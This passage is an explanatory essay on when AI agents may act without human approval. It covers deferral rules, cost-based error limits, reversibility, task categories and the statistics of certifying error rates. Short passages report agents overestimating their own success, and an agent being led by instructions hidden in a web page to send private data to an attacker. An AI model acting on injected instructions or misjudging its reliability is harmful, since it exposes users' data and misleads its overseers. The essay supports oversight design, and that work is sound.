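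Unfamiliar cases are a particular problem. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the evidence points both ways, from novel ones, where the system had little or no training data. A refund agent may correctly report that it is unsure which of two readings of a receipt is right, but still be confidently wrong about a type of receipt that was not in its training data.

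### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the cost of passing a case on as fixed, but the person who receives it may be good at some cases and bad at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to take the next decision-maker's accuracy into account.

One example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. It should also pass on more cases of the illnesses the doctor knows well. Likewise, if the doctor judges one group of patients unfairly, a less biased model should defer less often on that group.

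The training loss counts the model's own errors when it answers, and the doctor's errors plus a fixed penalty when it defers. Madras and colleagues prove that this method reduces to the older approach if the doctor's expected loss is the same on every case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) provides a training method that has theoretical guarantees and needs only samples of the expert's past decisions. To use it, a company would need records of what its clerk decided and whether each decision was right.

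Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies the idea to a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one. At the end of its work, the small model should hand over if its chance of being right is below

(larger model's chance of being right) − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error)

If the larger model is right 95% of the time and a handover costs 2% as much as an error, the small model should hand over any task it has less than a 93% chance of getting right. Shaikh proves that the extra cost of a flawed system depends on how accurately the small model estimates that chance, so the most damaging failure is a small model that is confident when it is wrong.

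### Whether language models follow the rule

When no threshold is set for them, language models use very different ones. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model learned how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that type of case, made its prediction, and chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. The study then estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases.

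That implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would probably pass on most cases even if they were always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. Newer models may behave differently, but a company couldn't predict how from these results.

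Stating the costs helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as passing a case on, which made 75% the best threshold, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice 65% of the time by default, 76% when given the costs, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B improved only with both changes, from 62% to 79%.

After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time when the prompt stated its accuracy, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy. When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the model invented one, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score dropped to about 84%.

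Another approach is to put the threshold in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*, and that it will get 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above *t*, as in Chow's rule. The refund threshold of 97.5% gives a penalty of 39 points.

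Earlier attempts to train a model this way failed because a standard training step rescaled the rewards, which removed most of the difference between one target and another. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) changed that step. Raising the target from 10% to 90% then increased the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model declined from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy was still well below the 90% target, so a company could not rely on a written instruction to be 97.5% sure.

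Reviewers also have limited time, so the cost of a review changes from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model that passes questions to a queue of experts. The best threshold falls as the queue grows, because each new case delays the others. If a backlog tripled the cost of reviewing a refund to $6, the permitted error rate would rise to 7.5%, and the agent with a 5% error rate could act alone until the queue cleared. This lowers the average cost, but the agent gets the least supervision on the busiest days.

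Saketos and colleagues also point out that a system learning from reviews never finds out whether the answers it lets through are right. If it overestimates its accuracy on one kind of case, it will stop sending those cases for review and never correct the mistake. They avoid this by having the system assume the lowest accuracy consistent with its evidence, so that it keeps sending cases for review until it has good reason to stop.

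Partial review can also make sense when one error leads to others. The break-even rule requires reviewing either all of a category's actions or none, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) analyses a case where each unreviewed error does more damage as the share of unreviewed actions grows. In its example, if the basic harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review. If the harm is 80% of that cost, the share falls to 8%.

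### Catastrophic and irreversible errors

Some critics reject this approach for the most serious actions. In *Higher AI Accuracy Does Not Justify More Autonomy*, Proctor argues that accuracy reduces how often an agent errs but not how much harm each error does. His example is an agent that pays out the proceeds of house sales. At 99.99% accuracy, it sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, and a family may lose everything it got for its home. Proctor, whose consultancy sells training in AI agents, would leave that step to a human however accurate the agent was.

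The break-even rule partly supports this view. Suppose a lost payment costs $400,000, and a $20 phone call catches 80% of errors. The permitted error rate is then 1 in 16,000. Proctor's agent exceeds that rate, so it needs a check on every payment, but an agent that erred once in 100,000 payments would not. People also mistype account numbers. If employees do so once in 5,000 payments, leaving the step to them would ruin twice as many families as Proctor's agent would.

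Treating the loss as infinite doesn't fix the argument. The permitted error rate for acting alone would drop to zero, but a reviewed agent and an unaided employee would also have infinite expected losses, so the rule would give no basis for choosing between them.

Proctor's point about correlated errors is stronger. People tend to make separate mistakes, while an agent with a flawed rule repeats the same mistake until someone notices. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 payments a month. Independent errors at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost it about $400,000 a month. If the errors instead came in batches of 120, once every ten years on average, a single batch would cost $48 million and might bankrupt the firm. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so a rule based on average cost would treat the two agents alike.

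Organisations can respond by limiting the loss, making the action reversible or banning it.

**Caps on loss.** If the agent may pay refunds only up to $40, and a bad one costs no more than that, the permitted error rate rises to 6.25%. The agent could then pay small refunds alone, provided that it gets no more than 5% wrong. It also needs a daily cap on total refunds, to limit the damage from a repeated mistake and to stop it from splitting a large refund into small ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule, under which the agent turns to a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit.

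Insurance caps the company's loss but not the total harm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes premiums based on an agent's records of its actions, with an extra charge for the worst outcomes. It also shows that an insurer can't remove the risk by covering more customers, because losses don't average out if a faulty model update hits all of them at once. In tests on 1,000 records of coding agents, stepping in when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The dollar figures came from the paper's own rules, because no history of real claims exists yet.

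**Reversibility.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost". If the company can restore any deleted record from a backup for $10, the limit for deletions rises from 0.05% to 25%, and the agent passes. But if the backup fails 1% of the time, the average cost of a wrong deletion is about $60, which lowers the limit to 4.2%, and the agent fails again. For an agent with a 10% error rate to pass, the backup would have to work about 99.7% of the time.

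*Can You Undo It?* (2026) offers software that sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are and, by default, asks for approval for the three hardest to undo. The software relies on the organisation to provide backups and is meant to be used alongside limits based on severity. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to roll back mistakes in only 27 of 435 works on agents' memory, and even fewer had a way to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

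*How much can you delegate to agents?* (Yoon, 2026), a guide for software engineers, bases autonomy only on how easy the work is to check and undo. These factors correspond to *r*, *h* and *C* in the break-even rule, but the guide leaves out *e*, the agent's error rate.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that monitoring can't protect against an instantaneous, irreversible act, because it is over by the time anyone detects it. If the act has a constant hazard Λ per year, the chance that it happens within *T* years is 1 − e^(−Λ*T*). At 1% a year, that is 9.5% over a decade. The only ways to reduce the risk are to take the action away from the agent or to build in a delay before it takes effect.

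The conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing done while the agent is running affects the hazard. An alarm that sounds after a payment has left doesn't affect it, but a clerk who must approve the payment first does. The argument therefore rules out relying on monitoring for actions like payments, but leaves open whether approval in advance is good enough. A ban also has drawbacks, since either someone else must do the task, with their own errors, or it goes undone.

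Bans and cost calculations can work together. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes hard limits on critical errors, such as a wrong amount or account number, that good performance elsewhere cannot offset. It compares average scores only among systems that meet every limit. A company could likewise ban the few actions that might destroy it and use break-even rates for the rest, which seems the most sensible answer to Proctor's objection.

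### Who sets the costs, and who bears them

The break-even rate is less objective than it looks because it depends on a figure that somebody has to choose. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the costs are usually unknown in practice, and proposes instead to limit how many cases a system may decline. This avoids having to estimate the costs, but the amount of risk accepted then depends on how many cases reviewers can handle.

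A rough estimate of what an error costs is often enough. Acting alone is cheaper when *C* is below *r* ÷ (*he*), which is $250 for the company's replies, $50 for its refunds and $25 for its deletions. Managers may disagree about whether losing a customer's record costs $500 or $50,000, but both figures are above $25, so the agent fails the test for deletions either way. Replies are harder to judge, because a bad one that led to a lawsuit could cost far more than $250. Even then, the average cost of a bad reply would stay under $250 if no more than 1 in 1,000 led to a $200,000 lawsuit and the rest cost $5 each.

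The estimated cost of an error should include all its consequences. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit which later corrections are possible. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends that the people responsible for the business, its controls and its risks define the losses together, in advance and in writing. Where they have no evidence for a dollar figure, they should use ranked severity classes.

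Those people may still leave out harm to outsiders. If a wrong deletion costs a customer $4,800 and the company $200, a company that counts only its own losses will set the limit at 1.25% instead of 0.05%, and will let an agent act alone even if it errs 25 times as often as it should. The AI's developer may have even less reason to consider this harm. Xu and colleagues report that providers often disclaim responsibility for losses their agents cause, leaving users uncompensated. Liability rules could correct this by making whoever sets the limit pay the full cost of the errors.

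Compensating people for a mistake does not settle who is responsible for it. Xu and colleagues observe that organisations keep human sign-off partly to have someone accountable for costly mistakes. The break-even rule does not count this benefit, so under it a clerk who catches nothing is a waste of $2, even if customers value having a person who must answer for the decision. Some of that value could be included in *C* as the cost of lost trust, but a family that lost its savings may want an explanation that no payment can replace.

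Still, a clerk who approves hundreds of proposals without time to read them cannot give that explanation either, and would be blamed for decisions the clerk did not really make. It would be more honest to hold a named manager responsible for each category's permission and the cost estimates behind it. That manager can change the limit and can be asked why it was set at that level.

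## Dividing tasks into categories

A permitted error rate covers every task in its category, so it works only if those tasks are alike. For example, the company's error rate for refunds was 5% overall, but 1% for routine refunds and 37% for unusual ones.

A usable category meets four conditions:

1. Its tasks have similar error rates.
2. Their errors cost about the same. No single limit suits both $10 refunds and $10,000 ones.
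3. The company can recognise a member before the agent acts. "Refunds that turn out to be fraudulent" would be an informative category, but nobody can sort by it in time.
4. Members turn up often enough for the company to measure their error rate.

The fourth condition works against the first two. If the company split its refunds by ten product lines, five price bands and eight countries, it would have 400 fairly uniform categories, each with about two refunds a month. Collecting enough cases to measure the error rate in one category could take years.

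### Ways of dividing

| Divide by | Example | What it separates well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Billing, contracts, technical support | What the agent knows and doesn't know | One subject includes both harmless and harmful actions |
| Action | Read, edit, send, pay, delete | Costs of error | Says little about how often the agent errs |
| Difficulty | Number of steps | Error rates | Hard to know before the agent starts |
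| Agent's confidence | "90% sure" | Error rates, if the confidence is accurate | Agents are often overconfident |

A task's subject is usually its easiest feature to recognise, and AI models' accuracy varies by subject. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Their overall scores were 85.2% and 86.2%, but GPT-5.4 led 89% to 78% on contract law, and Claude Opus 4.6 led 100% to 83% on microeconomics. However, a single subject can include tasks whose errors cost very different amounts. Billing, for example, includes both looking up an invoice and paying out money.

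Dividing tasks by type of action accounts better for how much harm an error could do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists twelve classes of action, ordered mainly by how hard they are to reverse, from reading data to creating further agents. By this measure, an agent that reads files unsupervised is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Coding agents such as Claude Code also sort actions by type.

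Categories based only on an action's name are often too coarse. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) classifies each action together with its details, because deleting the records that match a filter is much less dangerous than deleting all of them. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* tested whether unsaved text could be recovered after an agent closed a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. In another test, restoring a file's earlier version undid the agent's edit but also erased changes that someone else had made since.

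Action type is also a poor guide to error rates, since the agent uses the same payment tool for routine and unusual refunds. A sensible approach is to divide tasks by action first, so that errors within each class do similar harm, and then split a class further where some feature of the task predicts errors.

### Autonomy levels from the number of steps

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, divide tasks by complexity and derive an autonomy level from the result. They gathered the available records of agents' actions on 43 sets of test tasks, then proceeded as follows:

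1. Group low-level actions, such as clicks, into meaningful steps, such as "adjust title fonts and sizes", and group those steps into larger tasks.
2. Count the smallest steps in each task. This number, *k*, is the task's complexity.
3. Calculate the success rate, SR(*k*), for tasks of each complexity.
4. Choose a required success rate, *H*, and find the highest complexity at which the agent reaches it:

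autonomy level = max {*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}

They count steps instead of using METR's measure, the time a person would need, because that time partly depends on the person's skill. To test the measure, they had a language model compare tasks one level apart, and it judged the task with more steps to be more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

They also sorted the tasks by subject and skill, using a US government database of occupations, so that each field had its own success curve. Success fell sharply as complexity rose, even in software engineering, one of the agents' best fields. Agents were more autonomous at design. They did better at reasoning and producing output than at finding information or coordinating with people. Outside computing, business and office work, few test tasks had more than six steps. Management and legal work are mostly digital but made up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the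 test examples, so a law firm would have to measure agents' performance itself.

The study predates models that can do a week's work, so its levels are out of date. The method is still useful, but it has two weaknesses for setting permissions. It counts steps from a record of what the agent did, while a company needs the number before the agent starts. The formula also takes the highest level that passes, even if a lower one fails. Suppose *H* is 80% and an agent succeeds at 90% of one-step tasks, 85% of two-step tasks, 70% of three-step tasks and 82% of four-step tasks. The formula puts the agent at level 4, but a company should stop at level 2 because the agent fails too many three-step tasks.

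The method also does not account for the consequences of errors. An 80% success rate means a 20% error rate, eight times the limit for refunds. Wang and colleagues suggest splitting tasks that are too complex into simpler ones. Splitting helps only if a person or a test checks each piece before the next begins, because an unchecked early mistake still spoils the result.

### The agent's own confidence

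Agents don't judge their own work well enough for their confidence to be a good way to sort tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated their chance of success after finishing a task. Gemini predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that most OpenAI models got slightly better at predicting success as they worked through multi-step tasks, while Claude models got worse.

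Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome, which cut its calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and actual success) from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but sorting tasks into categories mostly requires the first ability. Even accurate confidence doesn't measure how serious an error would be, so it is best used to split a category whose errors are about equally serious.

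### One row for each workflow

A security autonomy matrix combines two of these divisions. It is a table in which a security team records what its AI agents may do, with one row for each workflow, such as removing phishing emails. Within a row, the agent gets a separate autonomy level for each of five kinds of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The same format would suit the company's refunds:

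| Column | Entry for refunds |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reads orders and updates tickets alone; sends messages and pays refunds only with approval |
| Accountable person | Head of customer service |
| Human check | A clerk approves each message and payment |
| Remaining risk | The clerk misses a wrong refund; a daily cap limits the loss |
| When to reconsider | After a model upgrade, after three wrong refunds in a month, or in six months at the latest |

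If nobody renews a row by its expiry date, the agent needs approval for everything it used to do alone. This prevents permissions from lasting only because everyone has forgotten them.

In the matrix, a change counts as writing only if the agent could reverse it in the same system without a saved copy. Otherwise it counts as deleting, even if a backup exists. This is stricter than the break-even rule, but it makes sense because backups can fail or expire.

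The format's weak point is that it doesn't show how much evidence supports each decision. A team might give an agent more autonomy after three months without an incident, which means little if the agent did the task only five times. Each row should therefore also include the measured error rate and the number of cases used to calculate it.

### Hidden subgroups

A category can pass its test and still contain a group of tasks that the agent handles badly. Suppose the agent gets 2% of 1,000 refunds wrong, and 50 of them are in a foreign currency:

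| | Refunds | Wrong | Task error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All others | 950 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Whole category | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The foreign refunds are 5% of the category and cause 75% of its errors. The category's overall error rate is 2%, below the 2.5% limit, so the agent may pay all 1,000 refunds without review, at a cost of $2,000 in errors. Reviewing every refund would cost $2,400. Reviewing only the foreign refunds would reduce the total to $900, but a company that knows only the overall error rate cannot know this.

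Medical researchers call this hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The area under its ROC curve was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The area under the curve was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

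The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a clue. The overall figure looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had one. But patients with drains have already been diagnosed. The model was weakest on untreated collapsed lungs, which most need detecting because they can be fatal.

The same paper examined a model that caught 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 91.1% of one type. That type made up 13% of the fractures but about 7 of the 12 misses.

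Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance, but may leave some out. They can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook rare ones. Or a program can group similar cases and compare error rates. A simple program produced one group with many errors, in which 17% of the collapsed-lung images showed a drain, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. It failed to separate the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

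### Finding weak subgroups automatically

According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early tools for finding weak subgroups relied on information already in the records. These tools fail if nobody recorded the relevant feature, which is a common problem in medical imaging according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026). Later tools group cases that the model represents in similar ways. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that models learn to ignore irrelevant differences during training. If a model represents images from two scanners almost identically, grouping by representation may not reveal that it does worse on one of them.

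Chen and colleagues use a language model to read the test questions and suggest ways to divide them into groups, without seeing how any model answered. A program then picks the division that best separates the questions by model performance, and splits the resulting groups again. The researchers built the groups from half of each test and checked them on the other half, where the ranking of weak groups was largely the same.

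GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored within a point of each other on a reading test, but GPT-5.4, the newer model, did 41 points worse on calculations with large numbers. A company that checked only the total score before upgrading would have missed this drop.

Some of these gaps may be partly due to chance, because the groups can be small. The largest gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 was in anatomy, where they scored 61.9% and 81.0%. Those percentages match 13 and 17 right answers out of 21, so the gap may be only four questions. Comparing many small groups will also produce some large differences by chance. Chen and colleagues tested models on single questions, not as agents.

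*ProbeAgent* (2026), which covers agents, collected 1,244 failures and derived 536 descriptions of what went wrong, such as handing a customer to a human and then omitting the required closing steps. These descriptions help developers fix agents but are less useful for deciding which tasks an agent may do on its own. There are only about two failures per description, so most of the described problems are too rare to measure. Many also involve something the agent does partway through a task, which is too late to help sort tasks before they begin.

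A description of a group with a high error rate can also mislead. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), people described groups of images on which a model did badly. Different people gave different explanations, and even when a description fitted most of a group, the model did not necessarily fail on all images of that kind. So if most of an agent's bad refunds involve gift cards, the company should measure the error rate on a fresh set of gift card refunds before making them a category.

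### When tasks land in the wrong category

Good categories don't help if tasks end up in the wrong ones. Call whoever or whatever assigns tasks to categories the sorter. Suppose a permitted category should contain *n* tasks with error rate *e*, and a riskier category *N* tasks with error rate *E*. If the sorter puts a share *m* of the risky tasks into the permitted category, its true error rate is

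(*ne* + *mNE*) ÷ (*n* + *mN*)

The table applies this to the 800 routine refunds, which the agent pays alone, and the 100 unusual ones, which a clerk should review.

| Unusual refunds sorted as routine (*m*) | Error rate of refunds paid alone | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | $1,740 |
| 10% | 1.4% | $2,016 |
| 20% | 1.9% | $2,292 |
| 35% | 2.5% | $2,706 |
| 50% | 3.1% | $3,120 |

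At 35%, the error rate reaches the limit, and sorting no longer saves money compared with the $2,700 cost of reviewing every refund. The agent performs equally well in every row.

If a company tests its agent only on refunds that experts have sorted correctly, it will measure a 1% error rate and miss the errors that come from unusual refunds being sorted as routine. Auditing the refunds the agent actually pays on its own would reveal the true rate, but not whether the errors come from the agent or the sorter. The company therefore needs to measure the sorter's errors separately. The sorter is a detector of risky tasks. Its miss rate is *m*, and a routine refund that it sends to the clerk is a false alarm. To estimate *m*, an expert can re-sort a random sample of the refunds that the sorter passed as routine. If *m* is 20%, about two or three in every 100 of them will be unusual.

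### Who sorts

Developers know what their tools do, and the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools, lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example. Unmarked tools count as potentially destructive. Under the standard, applications should not rely on these marks unless they come from a trusted source, since a tool marked read-only could still delete files.

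Developers can also make honest mistakes. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, found a mismatch between one tool's description and its code. According to the description, the tool would return an error if the agent edited a file it hadn't read, but the code contained no such check.

*Can You Undo It?* compared developers' marks with its own catalogue for 481 tools and found that the two implied different classes for 118. For 20 tools, the developer's mark would have let an agent proceed where the catalogue required approval, and for 41, the mark would have required approval where the catalogue let the agent proceed. The catalogue is not fully reliable either. When one of its creators reviewed 148 entries with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the catalogue's, and most of the others were stricter.

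A separate classifier can sort each request into a category as it arrives. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort test tasks by subject and skill, and its labels matched human annotators' labels about 90% of the time. Disagreements came mostly from vague descriptions, and customers' requests are often vague too. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could count as media work or as programming.

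The agent has the most information about what it is about to do. In *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), a toolkit for building coding agents, a language model can rate the risk of each proposed action, and a separate policy decides whether the user must approve the action. But one misunderstanding can cause both a bad action and a low risk rating. An agent that mistakes a disputed refund for a routine one will probably pay it and rate it as low-risk.

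Users know things the others don't, such as whether a backup exists. But a clerk with a backlog has a reason to classify a doubtful refund as routine. A developer has a similar reason to mark a tool as harmless if it keeps triggering approval requests, and training may reward an agent for finishing tasks without interruption. These incentives can distort the categories even if nobody lies, as long as people settle doubtful cases in the way that is convenient for them.

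One warning sign is a shift in the labels after a permission takes effect. If 89% of refunds counted as routine before the agent could pay routine refunds on its own, and 97% do a few months later, the increase probably comes more from a change in how refunds are sorted than from a change in customers. A company can let anyone move a task to a stricter category but require the accountable manager's agreement to move it to a looser one. *Can You Undo It?* puts any action it doesn't recognise in the strictest class, and advises lowering an action's class only when it matches a narrow, known-safe form. The form needs to be narrow because, for example, a database command that starts with "SELECT" usually just reads data but can also call a function that changes it.

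### Long tasks that mix categories

To handle a return, an agent might read a complaint, check the stock, write to the customer and pay a refund. If the company labels the whole task "customer service", the refund gets too little scrutiny, but if it labels the task "payment", a clerk has to approve every stock check. Mixed tasks like this are common. Wang and colleagues found that 77% of the test tasks they examined involved more than one field of work, and a third needed at least four skills.

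A single reversibility score for a whole task can hide one irreversible action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on a task's tools and is known before the agent starts. A task with 99 harmless edits and one wire transfer could have a ratio close to 1.

It is better to label each action and have the agent pause before those that need approval. If an action belongs to two classes, the stricter rule should apply. Even then, harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it, which none of them could do alone. An agent that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages can follow instructions hidden in a page and send the data to an attacker. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers conclude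 that risk depends on the whole session, so a label on one tool is not enough to judge it.

*Can You Undo It?* tested a rule that, once an agent has read any data in a session, requires approval before the agent contacts an outside destination that isn't on an approved list. In recorded runs, the rule would have paused all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, while a rule that only separated reading from writing would have paused 18. The first rule would have paused the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. It would have added nine approval requests to the 1,895 in 1,209 harmless runs.

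Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates that if errors are independent, an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right will complete 20 steps without error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The paper calls this an upper bound because errors are often correlated, but correlation can also raise the completion rate. If all the errors fell in the same 5% of runs, the agent would complete 95% of its tasks. The company therefore can't calculate a long task's error rate from the error rates of its steps, and has to measure whole tasks as well.

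A clerk who approves only the last step may also miss an earlier mistake. If the agent misread the order, an $80 refund can look reasonable on the approval screen, so the clerk needs to see the original order next to the proposed payment.

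## How many trials it takes to establish an error rate

An agent that has made no mistakes in 10 deletions has the same observed error rate, 0%, as one that has made none in 10,000. But a short record can be error-free by luck. An agent that gets one deletion in ten wrong still has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right.

The company should therefore compare each category's limit with the upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the test results at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, the bound is 25.9% after 10 deletions without an error and 0.03% after 10,000. Only the longer record meets the 0.05% limit for deletions.

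In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the 25.9% figure to criticise the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. They sell a product with stricter requirements, but the arithmetic is easy to check. If every error rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh action fails is 1 in 12, or 8.3%. As they point out, the 25.9% figure does not measure this chance.

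A company that cared only about its average cost could use that kind of estimate instead of the bound, and would then need only 39 clean refunds or 1,999 clean deletions to grant permission. The bound is a safer basis for the decision because those numbers depend on what the company assumes before the test. A wrongly granted permission is also harder to notice than a needless review, since nobody is checking the work any more.

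### Tests with no errors

If an agent's error rate is *p* and its tasks are independent, the chance of *n* tasks without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To find how many clean trials a category needs, set *p* to the category's limit:

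*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − limit)

The table applies this to the limits that the company derived from its costs.

| Task category | Limit | Clean trials needed | Tasks a month | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply drafts | 50% | 5 | 9,000 | Under an hour |
| Refunds | 2.5% | 119 | 900 | 4 days |
| Record deletions | 0.05% | 5,990 | 100 | 5 years |

The company's current agent would probably fail the deletion test within days, since it gets one in ten deletions wrong. A nearly perfect agent would need five years to pass. The developer would probably replace the model several times in that time, and each new model would need a new test. So a company often can't certify the highest-stakes categories from its own record, because serious errors require a low error limit and the tasks may be rare.

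Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The same problem arises with subgroups of tasks. If the agent makes no errors on 50 foreign-currency refunds, the upper bound for that group is still about 6%, well above the limit. A bound that high is a reason to collect more cases, but it doesn't show that the agent handles these refunds badly.

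### Tests that allow a few errors

A good agent can easily fail a test that allows no errors. One that gets 0.5% of refunds wrong, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of getting 119 in a row right. A longer test can allow a few errors and still give 95% confidence that the error rate is below the limit.

The exact upper bound on the error rate after *k* errors in *N* trials, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate at which *k* or fewer errors would have a 5% chance. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound to certify automated control policies and calculates it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *N* − *k*.

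| Errors allowed | Refunds needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.5% error rate passes | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 55% | 5,990 |
| 1 | 188 | 76% | about 9,500 |
| 2 | 250 | 87% | about 12,600 |

The company has to choose a row before it sees the results. Suppose it starts with 119 refunds and extends the test to 188 if it finds one error. An agent whose true error rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

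The usual error bars on AI test scores are unsuitable here. They use the standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*), where *p* is the measured error rate and *N* is the number of trials. This is zero when the agent makes no errors, so even three error-free trials would give an error rate of zero with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests. With 100 questions, error bars meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

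Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too cautious and prefer Bayesian intervals or the approximate Wilson interval. For permissions, the caution is justified. With a one-sided Wilson bound, 106 clean refunds would suffice instead of 119, but an agent whose true error rate is exactly at the limit would pass 6.8% of the time.

### When real cases are too rare

The company could run its agent on a copy of the database and collect 5,990 simulated deletions in much less than five years. Simulated cases rarely have the same mix as real ones, but the company can correct for that if it knows the real mix. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) weights each class of test case by how often it occurs in use. For example, suppose the agent gets 30% of 1,000 simulated foreign-currency refunds wrong and 0.5% of 1,000 other refunds. Its raw error rate is about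 15%. If only 5% of real refunds are in a foreign currency, the weighted rate is about 2%.

Weighting cannot correct for cases the simulation leaves out. Suppose one real deletion in 1,000 involves a merged customer account, the agent always gets those wrong, and the simulation includes none. The true error rate is then at least 0.1%, twice the limit, however many simulated deletions the agent gets right.

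Another way to reduce the number of tests is to prove that some cases can't go wrong. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a target of one failure in a billion runs, which would take about 3 billion clean runs to establish by testing alone. If a proof covered all but a thousandth of the cases, about 3 million clean runs on the remaining cases would be enough. Similarly, a company needs fewer tests if its database blocks any attempt to delete a customer with an open order, because the agent can't make that mistake.

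Near misses provide evidence faster than disasters because they are more common. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent skips an identity check, but the caller happens to be the real account holder. Suppose the company's agent sometimes deletes a record without first checking for open orders, and one in 50 of those unchecked deletions destroys a record the company needed. If all wrong deletions happen this way, a 0.05% limit on wrong deletions is equivalent to a 2.5% limit on unchecked ones. The company could test that limit with 119 deletions, in about five weeks.

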